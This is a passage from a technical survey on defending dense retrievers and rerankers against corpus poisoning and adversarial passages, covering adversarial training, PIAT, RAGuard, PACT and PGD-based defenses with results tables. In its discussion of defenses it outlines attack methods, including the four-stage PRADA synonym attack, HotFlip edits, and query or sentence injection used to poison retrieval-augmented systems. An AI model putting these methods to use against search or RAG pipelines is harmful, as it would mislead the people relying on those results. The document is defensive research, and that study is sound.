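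*Illusions of Relevance* describes a much larger training run with passages that were easier to generate. For each training query, Tamber and Lin made two altered passages during training. One was a relevant passage with one or two unrelated sentences inserted, and the other was a random or scrambled passage with the query or its keywords inserted. They fine-tuned BGE-base, another BERT-sized retriever, in batches of 8,192, so within a few batches it had trained on more altered passages than SimLM did in total. Their loss treats the altered passages as extra negatives with a separate temperature, $\tau'$.

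The table gives results in percent for TREC DL 19, whose web passages come from the same collection as the training data, and for FiQA, a set of financial questions. The nDCG@10 values are multiplied by 100. Tamber and Lin did not attack the retriever they fine-tuned without altered passages.

| Measure | BGE-base | Fine-tuned without altered passages | With them, $\tau'=0.01$ | With them, $\tau'=0.011$ |
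|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query inserted, ranks first: DL 19 | 9.0 | – | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Query inserted, ranks first: FiQA | 43.4 | – | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Sentence inserted, in top five: DL 19 | 36.5 | – | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Sentence inserted, in top five: FiQA | 66.7 | – | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| nDCG@10: DL 19 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| nDCG@10: FiQA | 40.6 | 39.6 | 25.8 | 30.8 |

Training on adversarial passages as negatives can make a retriever far more resistant to those kinds of passages, but it can also seriously damage ordinary search. The retriever lost no ranking quality on DL 19, which uses web passages, but lost more than a third on FiQA, so a developer who tested only on web passages would have missed the damage.

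The small change in temperature matters because the loss divides each cosine by it. With $\tau'=0.011$, a poisoned passage needs a cosine of 0.88 to weigh as much as a relevant one at 0.80. A poisoned passage at 0.82 adds less than 0.01 to the loss, compared with 2.13 at the lower temperature. The higher temperature lets poisoned passages score somewhat above the relevant one, which may be why it protects less and harms search less.

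### Mislabeled negatives

Part of the damage on FiQA probably comes from the labels. A passage that answers the question still does so if it also contains an unrelated sentence, but the training labels marked such passages as negatives, and many genuine forum posts look just like them. Tamber and Lin also trained a classifier to detect their altered passages, and it flagged 3.2% of the untouched passages in FiQA but only 1.2% of those in MS MARCO. Labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. On CLIMATE-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, the classifier flagged only 0.3% of the passages, yet nDCG@10 was 23.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 16.9 with the altered passages.

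Suppose the relevant passage for the question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge gives three to four days. An attacker who replaces "fridge" with "refrigerator" and "keeps" with "lasts" may raise the passage's rank, but the passage still answers the question correctly. If the developer labels it as a negative, one training example pushes the score of this content up and another pushes it down. *ARHN* (2026), a paper on relabeling training data, describes how mislabeled negatives produce conflicting gradients and push a retriever's vectors away from relevant text. The contrastive loss makes this worse because it gives the most weight to the highest-scoring negatives, and relevant passages tend to score high.

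Even ordinary training data contains relevant passages mislabelled as negatives. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find and relabel them. Two retrievers trained on the corrected data gained 0.7 to 1.4 points of nDCG@10 on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks from many fields. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* cites this work as evidence that well-chosen negatives help against adversaries, but those gains are in ordinary ranking quality on unfamiliar subjects.

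When the generator starts from a relevant document, even nonsensical output can be mislabeled as a negative. GPT-4o-mini judged that about 5% of the documents Li, Lupart and colleagues generated for TREC DL 19 still answered the query, and that a quarter still expressed the same information as the original. In a separate check, three specialists read 30 documents from each attack and judged that 10% of the generator's documents and 13% of HotFlip's answered the query. GPT-4o-mini had found none in the same sample. These rates are rough because the sample was small, but developers should read some of the generated text before labeling all of it as negative.

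The usual remedies for mislabeled negatives can backfire when the negatives are adversarial. One remedy discards negatives that score too close to the relevant passage, since those are the most likely to be relevant themselves. Successful poisoned passages are designed to score that high, so this filter would discard the most useful training examples. Another remedy uses a reranker to check the labels, but rerankers are vulnerable to many of the same attacks.

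Checking with a large language model avoids some of this, since the two that Tamber and Lin tested rarely rated a passage as relevant just because a query had been inserted into it. But when one random sentence was added to the start of relevant passages, GPT-4o rated 98% of them as highly or perfectly relevant. *Illusions of Relevance* counts those ratings as successful attacks. The rating seems defensible for a passage that still contains the answer, and a developer who relied on it would relabel nearly all of these negatives as relevant.

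It is safer to start from passages that are already irrelevant, as Tamber and colleagues (2026) do for inserted queries. For most other edits, they drop the negative label and penalize the model only when the edited passage outscores its original. *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) changes the key parts of a relevant document and adds loss terms that place the result at a suitable point in the ranking, so it doesn't have to count as fully relevant or fully irrelevant.

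### False passages on the right subject

The rice passage could also say that rice keeps for three weeks. That is dangerous advice, and a developer would have good reason to label it as wrong. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, trained a retriever on falsehoods of this kind. A language model rewrote passages that contained the right answer, using three methods in equal numbers: adding made-up statements, reversing key facts, and inserting faulty reasoning. Of the 1,000 training examples from Natural Questions, 300 had such a rewrite as the negative, and the rest had a random passage. They fine-tuned MiniLM with a triplet loss, which compares one relevant passage $d^+$ with one negative $d^-$:

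$$L = \max\big(0,\; s(q,d^-) - s(q,d^+) + 0.2\big)$$

If a relevant passage scores 0.80 and a false one scores 0.82, this loss is 0.22. If the false passage's score drops to 0.78, the loss is 0.18, and it reaches zero only when that score is 0.60 or below. The contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.01 would be nearly zero well before the score fell that far.

They counted an attack as successful if the false passage outranked the right one and also misled the language model that wrote the answer. They measured this only on queries for which the retriever had brought up a poisoned passage. At a poisoning level of 10%, the success rate fell from 10.1% to 7.2%. At 5% it rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. Multiplying the rates by the number of queries shows how little lies behind them:

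| Poisoning level | Queries counted | Successes, retriever trained without rewrites | Successes, retriever trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 |

The improvement at 10% is a difference of two queries, and the deterioration at 5% is a difference of one. The trained retriever did worse at three of the four levels, although *RAGuard*'s abstract describes adversarial training as reducing attack success. These differences don't show that training helped or did harm, because each condition ran with a single random seed and even the largest gap, 4 successes against 9, could be chance (the lowest p-value an exact sign test could give is about 0.06). On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the rates were 0.8% and 0.7% of 2,481 queries, or about 20 and 17 successes.

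At 10% poisoning, the trained retriever ranked the right passage in the top five for 31.9% of queries, up from 25.9%. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have partly memorized which passages answer the training queries, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

A more basic reason to doubt that this training can work is that a dense retriever computes a passage's vector from the passage alone, and two passages that differ in one number get nearly the same vector. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test with ten groups of four documents that shared most of their words but gave different values, such as for a cancer drug's potency. The average cosine similarity between documents in a group was 0.977. The retriever ranked the right document first 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random.

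If the vectors of a true and a false passage have a cosine of 0.97, they are about 14 degrees apart, which limits how far their scores can differ. If the true passage has a cosine of 0.80 with the query, the false one can't score below about 0.63. The gap is then at most 0.17, which is less than the triplet loss margin of 0.2. Training therefore has to move the two vectors apart, and the network can do that for a passage it has never seen only if it has some way to tell which one is false.

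The retriever might already encode the fact, since retrievers start out as language models trained on a great deal of text. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, 2025) compared 12 retrieval models with the language models they were built from and found that training for retrieval reduces factual knowledge. All 12 still scored correct completions significantly higher than incorrect ones, which the paper attributes mostly to closeness of wording rather than factual reasoning. The scores seem to carry some information about truth, but a statistically significant average difference can be far too small to classify individual passages as true or false. Knowledge in the weights also can't help with facts newer than the model.

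A retriever might also learn to recognize false passages by their style. Kumar and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to distinguish their rewrites from the originals, but on Natural Questions it detected only about 23% of the rewrites. A retriever is unlikely to do much better, because it has to represent each passage as a single vector that it also uses to match topics. Any stylistic cues it did learn might be specific to the language model that wrote the rewrites.

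Better retrieval may even help the attacker. *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021) tested fake passages against a strong neural retriever, which often ranked them highly. The paper suggests that a more accurate retriever that can't recognize false information finds more of the false documents that look relevant.

Training on negatives is therefore better suited to poisoned passages whose fault is visible in the text, such as gibberish or a pasted-in query. Falsehoods probably need a check outside the retriever. *RAGuard* adds a filter that regenerates the answer with each retrieved passage left out in turn, then discards the passage whose removal changes the answer or reduces the model's uncertainty the most. With this filter, no attack on Natural Questions succeeded in the tests at 10% and 30% poisoning, whether or not the retriever had trained on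 false passages. The filter needs six runs of the language model to choose among five passages. Kumar and colleagues also expect it to fail when two poisoned passages make the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged.

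## Training the ranking to stay the same when passages are perturbed

A relevant passage that an attacker has reworded with synonyms usually still answers the query, so it makes a poor negative training example. The developer can leave the reworded passage unlabeled and train the network to give it the same rank as the original.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues introduced this objective for rankers in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023). Their method, PIAT, adds a term to the ranking loss that grows when an attack reorders the list. It cut the success rate of a synonym attack on a BERT reranker from 92.1% to 36.1% and slightly improved ordinary search. But they tested it only against the attack they trained it on, and later work offers little evidence of how it performs against others.

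### The synonym attack

A word substitution attack raises a passage's rank by replacing some of its words with synonyms. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, designed the one that PIAT uses. Their attacker sees only the order of the search results, without scores or gradients, and proceeds in four stages:

1. Send the target model many queries, treat its top results as relevant, and train an imitation of the model on them.
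2. Use the imitation's gradients to find the words that most affect the passage's rank.
3. Run PGD on the embeddings of those words, to find the shift that would lift the passage above the rest of the list.
4. Take the words in order of importance. Replace each with the synonym whose embedding is closest to the shifted one, and keep the replacement only if the target model now ranks the passage higher.

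The edited passage must stay close in meaning to the original, which the attacker checks with a sentence-embedding model. Wu and colleagues count any rise in rank as a success, so one replacement that passes stage 4 is enough.

Resistance to synonym swaps covers only a small part of what an attacker might try, because later attacks need fewer edits or don't use substitution. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) insert or substitute one word close in meaning to the query, and succeed up to 91% of the time against BERT and monoT5 rerankers. *VerTox* (2026) notes that repeated substitutions can spoil a passage's grammar and make it detectable by perplexity filters, and that recent attackers have language models write the text.

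### Splitting the ranking error in two

PIAT's loss comes from an analysis of ranking errors. Let $\pi_f(d)$ be the rank the model gives passage $d$ for some query, $\pi_y(d)$ the rank it deserves, and $\mathbb{B}(d)$ the set of versions an attacker can make by replacing up to a fixed share of its words with synonyms. Liu and colleagues define three errors:

- The natural ranking error, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of passages that the model puts at the wrong rank when nobody has edited them.
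- The boundary ranking error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that the model ranks correctly but that some allowed edit can lift by at least one place.
- The robust ranking error is the sum of the two. It counts every passage that is already misplaced or that an attacker can lift out of its correct place.

A developer can't measure the boundary error directly, because that requires the correct rank of every passage, and MS MARCO usually marks just one passage per query as relevant. The main theorem replaces it with a quantity that doesn't involve the correct ranks:

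$$R_{\text{bdy}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{d}\, \max_{d' \in \mathbb{B}(d)} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_f(d) \neq \pi_f(d')\}$$

The right-hand side is the share of all passages whose rank some allowed edit can change. This includes each passage counted in the boundary error, since an edit can lift it, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the boundary error. It also includes misplaced passages that an edit can move and correctly placed ones that an edit can only lower.

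Suppose a model puts four of ten passages in their correct places. Synonym swaps can lift three of those four and move five of the six misplaced ones. The natural error is 0.6 because six passages are misplaced, and the boundary error is 0.3 because three correctly placed passages can be moved. The robust error is the sum of the two, 0.9. The boundary error can't exceed the share of all passages that can be moved, which is 0.8 here. Training the model to keep all ten passages in place lowers this bound.

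Liu and colleagues also argue that their bound is tight, because the gap is no larger than the natural error. In the example, the gap is 0.5 and the natural error is 0.6. Their proof assumes that every change of rank crosses the boundary just above the passage's correct rank, which leaves out correctly placed passages that an edit can only lower. Even without that mistake, the result would be of little use for a list of 100 passages, because if the model wrongly puts the last passage first, all the others move down one place and the natural error is 100%. The theorem is a good reason to try the loss, but it doesn't predict how well the loss will work.

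### Three ways to compare two rankings

The full loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{nat}}$ is the usual contrastive loss on labeled passages. $L_{\text{adv}}$, which needs no labels, measures how much the ranking of a list changes when the attacker edits some of its passages. A higher weight $\lambda$ favors ordinary search performance over robustness, and the main experiments use 0.5.

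A change of rank is all or nothing and has no useful gradient, so $L_{\text{adv}}$ has to work with scores. Suppose the model gives three passages clean scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the attacker edits the third until it scores 2.5. The shares come from the same formula as in the contrastive loss, with each passage's $e^{\text{score}}$ divided by the total:

| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
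| Clean score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score after the attack on C | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Clean share | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Share after the attack | 33% | 12% | 55% |

The first version of $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. With clean shares $p_j$ and attacked shares $\tilde{p}_j$, it is

$$\sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{\tilde{p}_j} \approx 0.47$$

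and it would be zero if the attack had changed nothing. Liu and colleagues worry that this is too lenient on exactly the attack that matters most, in which one passage jumps from the bottom to the top and the others keep their relative order.

The second version, ListMLE, measures how probable the clean order is under the attacked scores. The probability comes from drawing the passages one at a time without replacement, each with a probability proportional to its $e^{\text{score}}$. With the clean scores, the chance of drawing A first is 0.665 and the chance of then drawing B is 0.731, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.486. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.72. With the attacked scores, the two chances are 0.331 and 0.182, and the loss rises to 2.81.

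The gradient of each loss matters more than its size. At these scores, the derivative with respect to C's attacked score is 0.46 for the KL loss and 1.36 for the ListMLE loss, so ListMLE pushes C's score back down about three times as strongly. ListMLE penalizes C once for competing with A and again for competing with B, and in a longer list the penalties add up over every passage that C has overtaken.

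However, the ListMLE loss doesn't fall to zero when the attack fails, and the model can reduce it by spreading its scores out. If the scores were 4, 2 and 0 and the attack had no effect, the loss would be 0.27 instead of 0.72. Training therefore also rewards the model for being more certain of its order, whether or not that order is right.

The third version, ListNet, compares the probabilities of all possible orders before and after the attack. For the six orders of three passages, the divergence is about 0.97. A list of 100 passages has about $10^{158}$ orders, so any implementation needs a shortcut. The usual shortcut considers only which passage comes first, and gives a divergence of 0.67 in this example. With it, ListNet is the KL version with the clean and attacked shares swapped, and it penalizes a passage more heavily when its share rises from small to large.

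### Results against the synonym attack

Liu and colleagues took the top 100 passages that BM25 found for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries and had each model rerank them. They then attacked nine passages per query, one from each block of ten between ranks 11 and 100, replacing up to 20 words in each. They used the same attack to generate the million altered passages for training.

PIAT was compared with three other defenses. Random augmentation adds two copies of each passage to the training data, with random synonyms replacing as many words as the attack would replace. Ordinary adversarial training adds the attacked passages to the training data and keeps the usual ranking loss. CertDR, from *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022), is a certified defense that scores many randomly reworded copies of a passage.

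The table gives the results for BERT. MRR@10 measures ranking quality by averaging, over all queries, one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attacked passages that rose in the ranking, even by one place.

| Training | Clean MRR@10 | Attacked MRR@10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1 |
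| Random synonym augmentation | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2 |
| CertDR (ASR defined differently) | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1 |
| PIAT with KL | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2 |
| PIAT with ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1 |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3 |

Training with random synonym substitutions, which requires only a list of synonyms and no attack, lowered the attack success rate by 29 points, about half the reduction from PIAT with ListNet. Using real attacked passages with the ordinary loss lowered it by another 8 points, and switching to the invariance loss lowered it by 19 more. The choice of loss seems to have mattered more than the choice between random and adversarial edits.

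PIAT was also the only defense that didn't make ordinary search worse. Liu and colleagues credit the unlabeled passages, which the invariance term can use but a supervised loss can't. Results were similar for the other two neural rankers in the study. With ListNet, the attack success rate fell from 95.1% to 48.3% for ConvKNRM, an older and weaker model, and from 90.3% to 35.0% for PROP, a BERT-like model with extra pre-training for search.

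The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In tests on BERT with $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8, values at the high end reduced robustness considerably for a marginal gain in clean MRR, while values at the low end reduced clean MRR noticeably for little extra robustness.

### How much protection that is

A passage that climbs only from rank 95 to rank 94 counts as a success, so a success rate of 36.1% doesn't mean that about a third of the attacked passages rose high enough for users to see them.

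The results for BM25 show how loose this condition is. BM25 has no gradients, so Liu and colleagues tested it on passages altered to fool BERT, and 56.4% of those still rose in its ranking. BM25 scores only the words that appear in the query, so swapping a synonym changes a passage's score only if it adds or removes a query word. The attack probably added some, for instance by replacing "refrigerator" with "fridge" when the query contained "fridge". BM25's MRR@10 fell from 0.187 to 0.162, so some of the altered passages must have overtaken relevant ones.

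But a passage can also rise without any change in its own score. The evaluation puts all nine attacked passages in the same list, so if one drops, every passage it falls behind moves up one place. Some of the successes for BM25, and perhaps for the neural rankers, may have happened this way.

Other measures still suggest that the protection is real. The attack lowered BERT's MRR@10 by 15.8% after standard training, 7.8% after ordinary adversarial training, and 4.2% after PIAT with ListNet. All nine attacked passages started below the top ten, so they could lower MRR@10 only by climbing a long way. A measure of how far passages move across the whole list also fell, from 32.3 to 7.2. It would still help to know how many attacked passages reached the top ten.

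A more serious limitation is that PIAT was trained and tested on the same attack, with the same kind of synonyms. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes CertDR for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's substitution strategy and word list, and PIAT had the same advantage in this test. Liu and colleagues, who proposed PIAT, acknowledge that they considered only one attack and leave unseen ones to future work. BM25's special treatment suggests that they ran the attack afresh against every neural ranker, though they don't say so explicitly for each defended version. If they reused passages made for the undefended models, the attack's true success rates would be higher.

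### What an unchanged ranking leaves unprotected

Keeping the ranking stable helps only if the ranking was good to begin with. If the model already ranks an irrelevant passage first, and synonym swaps leave it there, the KL term is zero and the correction has to come from $L_{\text{nat}}$, which depends on labels. The KL term can even make the mistake harder to correct, because it penalizes the model when an edit moves the irrelevant passage down.

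The same problem limits PIAT's use against corpus poisoning. The loss compares an edited passage with its original, but a passage that HotFlip builds from random text, or that a language model writes from scratch, has no original whose rank it should keep. A developer could treat the starting text as the original, but PIAT's experiments don't test this. They cover an attacker who rewords an existing page to raise its rank among a list of candidates, as in search engine optimization.

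Some perturbations should change the ranking. Replacing "cooked" with "boiled" in the rice passage should hardly matter, but replacing it with "raw" should lower the passage's rank for a question about cooked rice. The attack's similarity check should block most changes like the second, but the loss trains the model to ignore any that get through. *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning* argues for a more selective goal, in which the score changes a lot when someone edits the part of a document that answers the query and only a little when they edit the rest.

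### Retests and later versions

That paper also contains the only retest of PIAT against several kinds of attack. Besides PRADA, the retest used term spamming, which replaces random words with words from the query, MCARA, which was built for dense retrievers, and PAT. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) classes PAT as a trigger attack because it inserts a generated sentence.

| Fall in MRR@10 (%) | Ordinary adversarial training | CertDR | PIAT | Counterfactual training |
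|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spamming | 13.5 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| PRADA | 15.8 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| PAT | 16.9 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 13.7 |
| MCARA | 19.2 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 16.1 |

PIAT beat ordinary adversarial training against all four attacks, by 2.8 to 4.4 points, but this is weak evidence that its protection carries over to new attacks. The paper partly attributes PIAT's good results on PAT and MCARA to the fact that PIAT needs training data generated by the specific attack, so PIAT may have trained on each attack before being tested on it. The comparison also has no undefended model and no success rates, so it can't show how much of the damage PIAT prevented.

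The best evidence on dense retrievers comes from *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues applied PIAT's method to BERT-based retrievers with between half a million and about 80 million parameters, and it made them more robust at every size. The attack was again word substitution, this time on passages ranked 100 to 1,000. They measured the results with a loss similar to those used in training instead of a success rate.

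This adversarial training gave more robustness than training on hard negatives or noisy text, but it did poorly on ordinary search. That seems to conflict with PIAT, which had improved ordinary search in 2023. One likely reason is that the later comparison kept the total amount of training data fixed, so adversarial examples replaced a quarter or half of the ordinary ones, whereas PIAT's loss kept a full supervised term alongside the new one. In the later work, giving robustness less weight whenever the ordinary loss was relatively high produced a better balance between the two goals. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the retrievers with billions of parameters that now lead the benchmarks.

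More recent work compares scores instead of whole rankings, as Tamber and colleagues do with paraphrases. The newest example defends news recommenders, which work much like dense retrievers but with a user's reading history in place of the query. In Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, the attacker has a language model rewrite a headline, without changing the facts, so that the recommender ranks the article higher. The defense adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

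$$\left(\frac{f(h,\tilde{x}) - f(h,x)}{\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the recommender's score, $h$ the reading history, $x$ the original article and $\tilde{x}$ the version with the rewritten headline. The constant $\tau$ puts the difference on a common scale. Each time an article is used in training, the developer draws one rewrite at random from a pool that covers 16 combinations of language model and rewriting method, so the computation per training step doesn't grow with the size of the pool.

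Chen and colleagues ran two tests that PIAT's experiments lacked. In one, they removed the test attack's method from the training pool, and in the other, they retrained the attack against the defended model. The table shows their results for LANCE, their strongest attack, on three recommenders. All the test headlines came from a family of language models that the defense had never trained on.

| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
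|---|---|---|---|
| Average places gained, undefended | 1,444 | 2,275 | 959 |
| With PACT | 205 | 1,271 | 50 |
| With PACT, LANCE left out of training | 299 | 1,354 | 128 |
| With PACT, attack retrained against it | 213 | 1,249 | 47 |
| Share of rankings with any rise, undefended | 57.1% | 61.4% | 56.6% |
| With PACT | 52.6% | 55.4% | 53.3% |

For NAML, the average gain fell by 86%, but the share of rankings in which the article rose fell by less than five percentage points. In a catalog of 42,416 articles, almost any change in score moves an article, so a rewrite with no systematic effect would raise it about half the time. PIAT's success rate is hard to interpret for the same reason, although in a list of 100 passages a small change in score often does not change a passage's rank.

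The defense still mostly worked in both tests, but unevenly. On NRMS, the rewritten articles still gained more than 1,200 places on average, and nDCG@10, measured with the rewritten headlines in place, was 0.8% lower than without the defense. Training on more varied rewrites also helped. With the same loss and amount of data, rewritten articles gained an average of 372 places on NAML across three attacks when the training rewrites came from a single source, compared with 53 when they came from the full pool.

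PACT's penalty is symmetric, and PIAT's comparison of rankings largely is too, so training discourages the model from lowering a rewritten headline's score as much as from raising it. But only a higher score helps the attacker, and the defender would want manipulative wording to lower the score.

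## Penalizing score gains and perturbing token embeddings during training

Tamber and colleagues trained a dense retriever and a reranker with a penalty that applies only when an edit raises a passage's score, which leaves the model free to lower a passage's score for manipulative wording. In separate runs, they trained on small worst-case shifts of the token embeddings, and then they combined the two methods. Both methods create new perturbations from the current weights in every training step, so the perturbations can't become outdated the way stored poisoned passages can. To limit the compute needed for each step, Tamber and colleagues allow one round of editing or one gradient step per perturbation, while an attacker may take hundreds.

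### The fast gradient sign method

Shifting a network's input along a gradient is a technique from image classification. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to suggest training on such shifted inputs with their correct labels. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an input $x$ with label $y$ to

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

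where $L$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ a small constant. Every number in the input moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, depending on which direction raises the loss. In an image these numbers are pixel values, and in a ranker they are the coordinates of the token embeddings, 768 per token in BERT. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019) notes that repeating the step makes the attack stronger.

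Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the gradient of the loss is (3, −0.1), and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. FGSM adds 0.01 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.01 from the second, which should raise the loss by about 0.03 + 0.001 = 0.031.

Training with FGSM adds a weighted loss on the shifted input to the loss on the clean input. The shift depends on the network's parameters, so an exact derivative of this sum would have to account for how the shift changes with them. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) explains that training methods treat the shift as a constant instead.

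Lupart and Clinchant (2023) applied FGSM training to BERT-based retrievers. They compared dense retrievers with sparse ones, which represent a text by weights on vocabulary words, and trained each kind with and without distillation, in which a retriever learns to reproduce a stronger model's scores. FGSM training improved results for multiple retrievers on data like the training data, on unfamiliar data, and on queries with typos.

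Lupart and Clinchant mention malicious attacks as one reason for making retrievers more robust, but none of these three tests includes an attacker. Unlike someone who makes a typo in a query, a corpus poisoner deliberately searches for the passage that does the most damage. Tamber and colleagues call the study the closest earlier work in retrieval, but say it addresses effectiveness rather than adversarial robustness. The study's results suggest that perturbing embeddings won't ruin ordinary search, but they don't show whether it stops poisoned passages.

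One plausible reason that worst-case noise improves ordinary search is that it makes easy training examples useful again. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 over all seven negatives brings the loss close to zero. If a small shift of the embeddings cuts the lead to 0.02, the loss on the shifted version is 0.67, and the network has to widen the gap. Tamber and colleagues cite FreeLB and ALUM, two language-model methods from 2019 and 2020 that also train on perturbed embeddings, as evidence that the technique can improve both robustness and task performance.

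### One-step PGD

Tamber and colleagues use PGD with a single step. They allow any perturbation whose length is at most $\varepsilon$, so the perturbation has to stay inside a ball around the embeddings. In the two-coordinate example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw a random perturbation inside the ball, for example (0.006, −0.004).
2. Compute the gradient of the contrastive loss at the perturbed embedding and move along it. If the gradient is again (3, −0.1) and the step is 0.01 long, the perturbation becomes (0.0160, −0.0043).
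3. This perturbation is 0.0166 long, which is outside the ball, so shrink it to a length of 0.01. The result is (0.0097, −0.0026).
4. Compute the loss with this perturbation $\delta$ and add it to the clean loss, then update the weights to lower the sum, $L(x) + L(x+\delta)$.

FGSM moves both coordinates by the same amount, although the first matters thirty times as much. The PGD step is almost entirely along the first coordinate. The random start varies where training computes the gradient, so the network is less likely to appear robust only because its gradients at the clean embeddings are misleading.

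The perturbation covers every token in the batch, including the query. Its changes to the passages tend to lower the relevant passage's score and raise the scores of the strongest negatives. An attacker who adds text to a collection can't change the query or anyone else's passages, so part of this training guards against changes that a corpus poisoner can't make. That part may still help with typos and unusual wording.

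A bigger concern is how small the shifts are. For the retriever, the medium setting of $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-8}$, or about 0.004. Even if each token gets the full $\varepsilon$, a shift spread evenly over 768 coordinates changes each of them by only 0.00014. That is almost certainly far too little to turn one word's embedding into another's. PGD training therefore smooths the scores very close to real text, and it protects against word swaps only if the smoothness extends much further. It evidently didn't in the classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on noisy embeddings, where 87% of character attacks still succeeded.

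PGD-style training has worked better in chatbots. Tamber and colleagues report that it has often made generative models more robust to several families of attack, though somewhat less useful. They knew of no earlier work that had tested PGD as a defense for retrievers or rerankers.

### A penalty for gaining score

Editing the text itself produces larger changes, and the result is always something an attacker could actually write. For each passage $p$ in the batch, Tamber and colleagues make an edited copy $\tilde{p}$ and add a squared hinge penalty to the contrastive loss:

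$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(q,\tilde{p}) - s(q,p)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero if the copy scores no higher than the original, and otherwise it grows with the square of the gain. The constant $w$ sets how much the penalty counts. Tamber and colleagues use this rule for three kinds of edit:

- Rudimentary edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip swaps make a single round of gradient-guided token replacements.
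- Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence from MS MARCO or Wikipedia. The sentences are 30 to 300 characters long and contain at least five words, including a verb and a noun. Tamber and colleagues keep the sentences for training separate from those for testing.

The rule needs no relevance label, so it works for both relevant and irrelevant passages. A relevant passage with an advertisement pasted into it can still count as relevant, as long as the advertisement doesn't raise its score. When Tamber and Lin labeled such passages as negatives, their retriever lost more than a third of its nDCG@10 on FiQA. With the penalty, even the strongest injection training lowered nDCG@10 on FiQA only from 40.7 to 39.3, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison.

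The penalty also suits corpus poisoning better than PIAT's experiments did, because a HotFlip attack starts from some passage in the collection and the penalty compares the edited text with that starting point. But training applies the penalty only to edits of clean text, never to a passage that has already been edited a hundred times, and squaring the gain makes the penalty tiny when the gain is small. If an attacker gained 0.0005 in cosine with each of 500 edits, the passage would rise by 0.25 in total, enough to overtake almost any other passage.

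Query injection has its own rule. Tamber and colleagues insert the query only into irrelevant passages, and penalize the result $\tilde{p}^-$ only if it outscores the relevant passage $p^+$:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(q,\tilde{p}^-) - s(q,p^+)\big)^2$$

Suppose the relevant passage has a cosine of 0.80 and an irrelevant one has 0.60. If the inserted query lifts the irrelevant passage to 0.75, this penalty is zero, whereas the rule for other edits would penalize the gain of 0.15. If it lifts the passage to 0.82, the penalty applies to the excess of 0.02. The looser rule makes sense because query words are normally good evidence of relevance, and a model that ignored them would rank passages poorly. HotFlip training carries some risk of teaching a model to ignore them, since the token that raises the score most may well be a query word.

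### What the penalty permits

Unlike the penalties in PIAT and PACT, the hinge penalizes only score increases. If an edit lowers a passage's score from 0.70 to 0.60, the hinge penalty is zero, while a squared difference would be 0.01 before weighting. If the edit raises the score to 0.72, both penalties are 0.0004. A passage full of scrambled words is usually worse for the reader than the original, so there is no reason to make the model score them equally.

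Tamber and colleagues do use the two-sided version for paraphrases, because a good paraphrase should score neither higher nor lower than the original. They had Gemma-3-12B, an open language model from Google, reword each passage without changing its content, and trained on the squared difference between the original's score and the paraphrase's score.

The hinge doesn't penalize a model for lowering scores, which could hurt honest writers. Many genuine forum posts contain misspellings or a stray off-topic sentence, and the model could score them much lower as a result. Only the contrastive loss discourages this, and only to the extent that the training data includes relevant passages with such flaws.

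The gradient also pushes the original passage's score up as strongly as it pushes the edited copy's score down, because either change closes the gap. Raising the original's score is wrong when the passage is irrelevant. The contrastive loss counteracts this when the passage is a close competitor, and a developer could also block the gradient through the original's score.

### Models, data and training strengths

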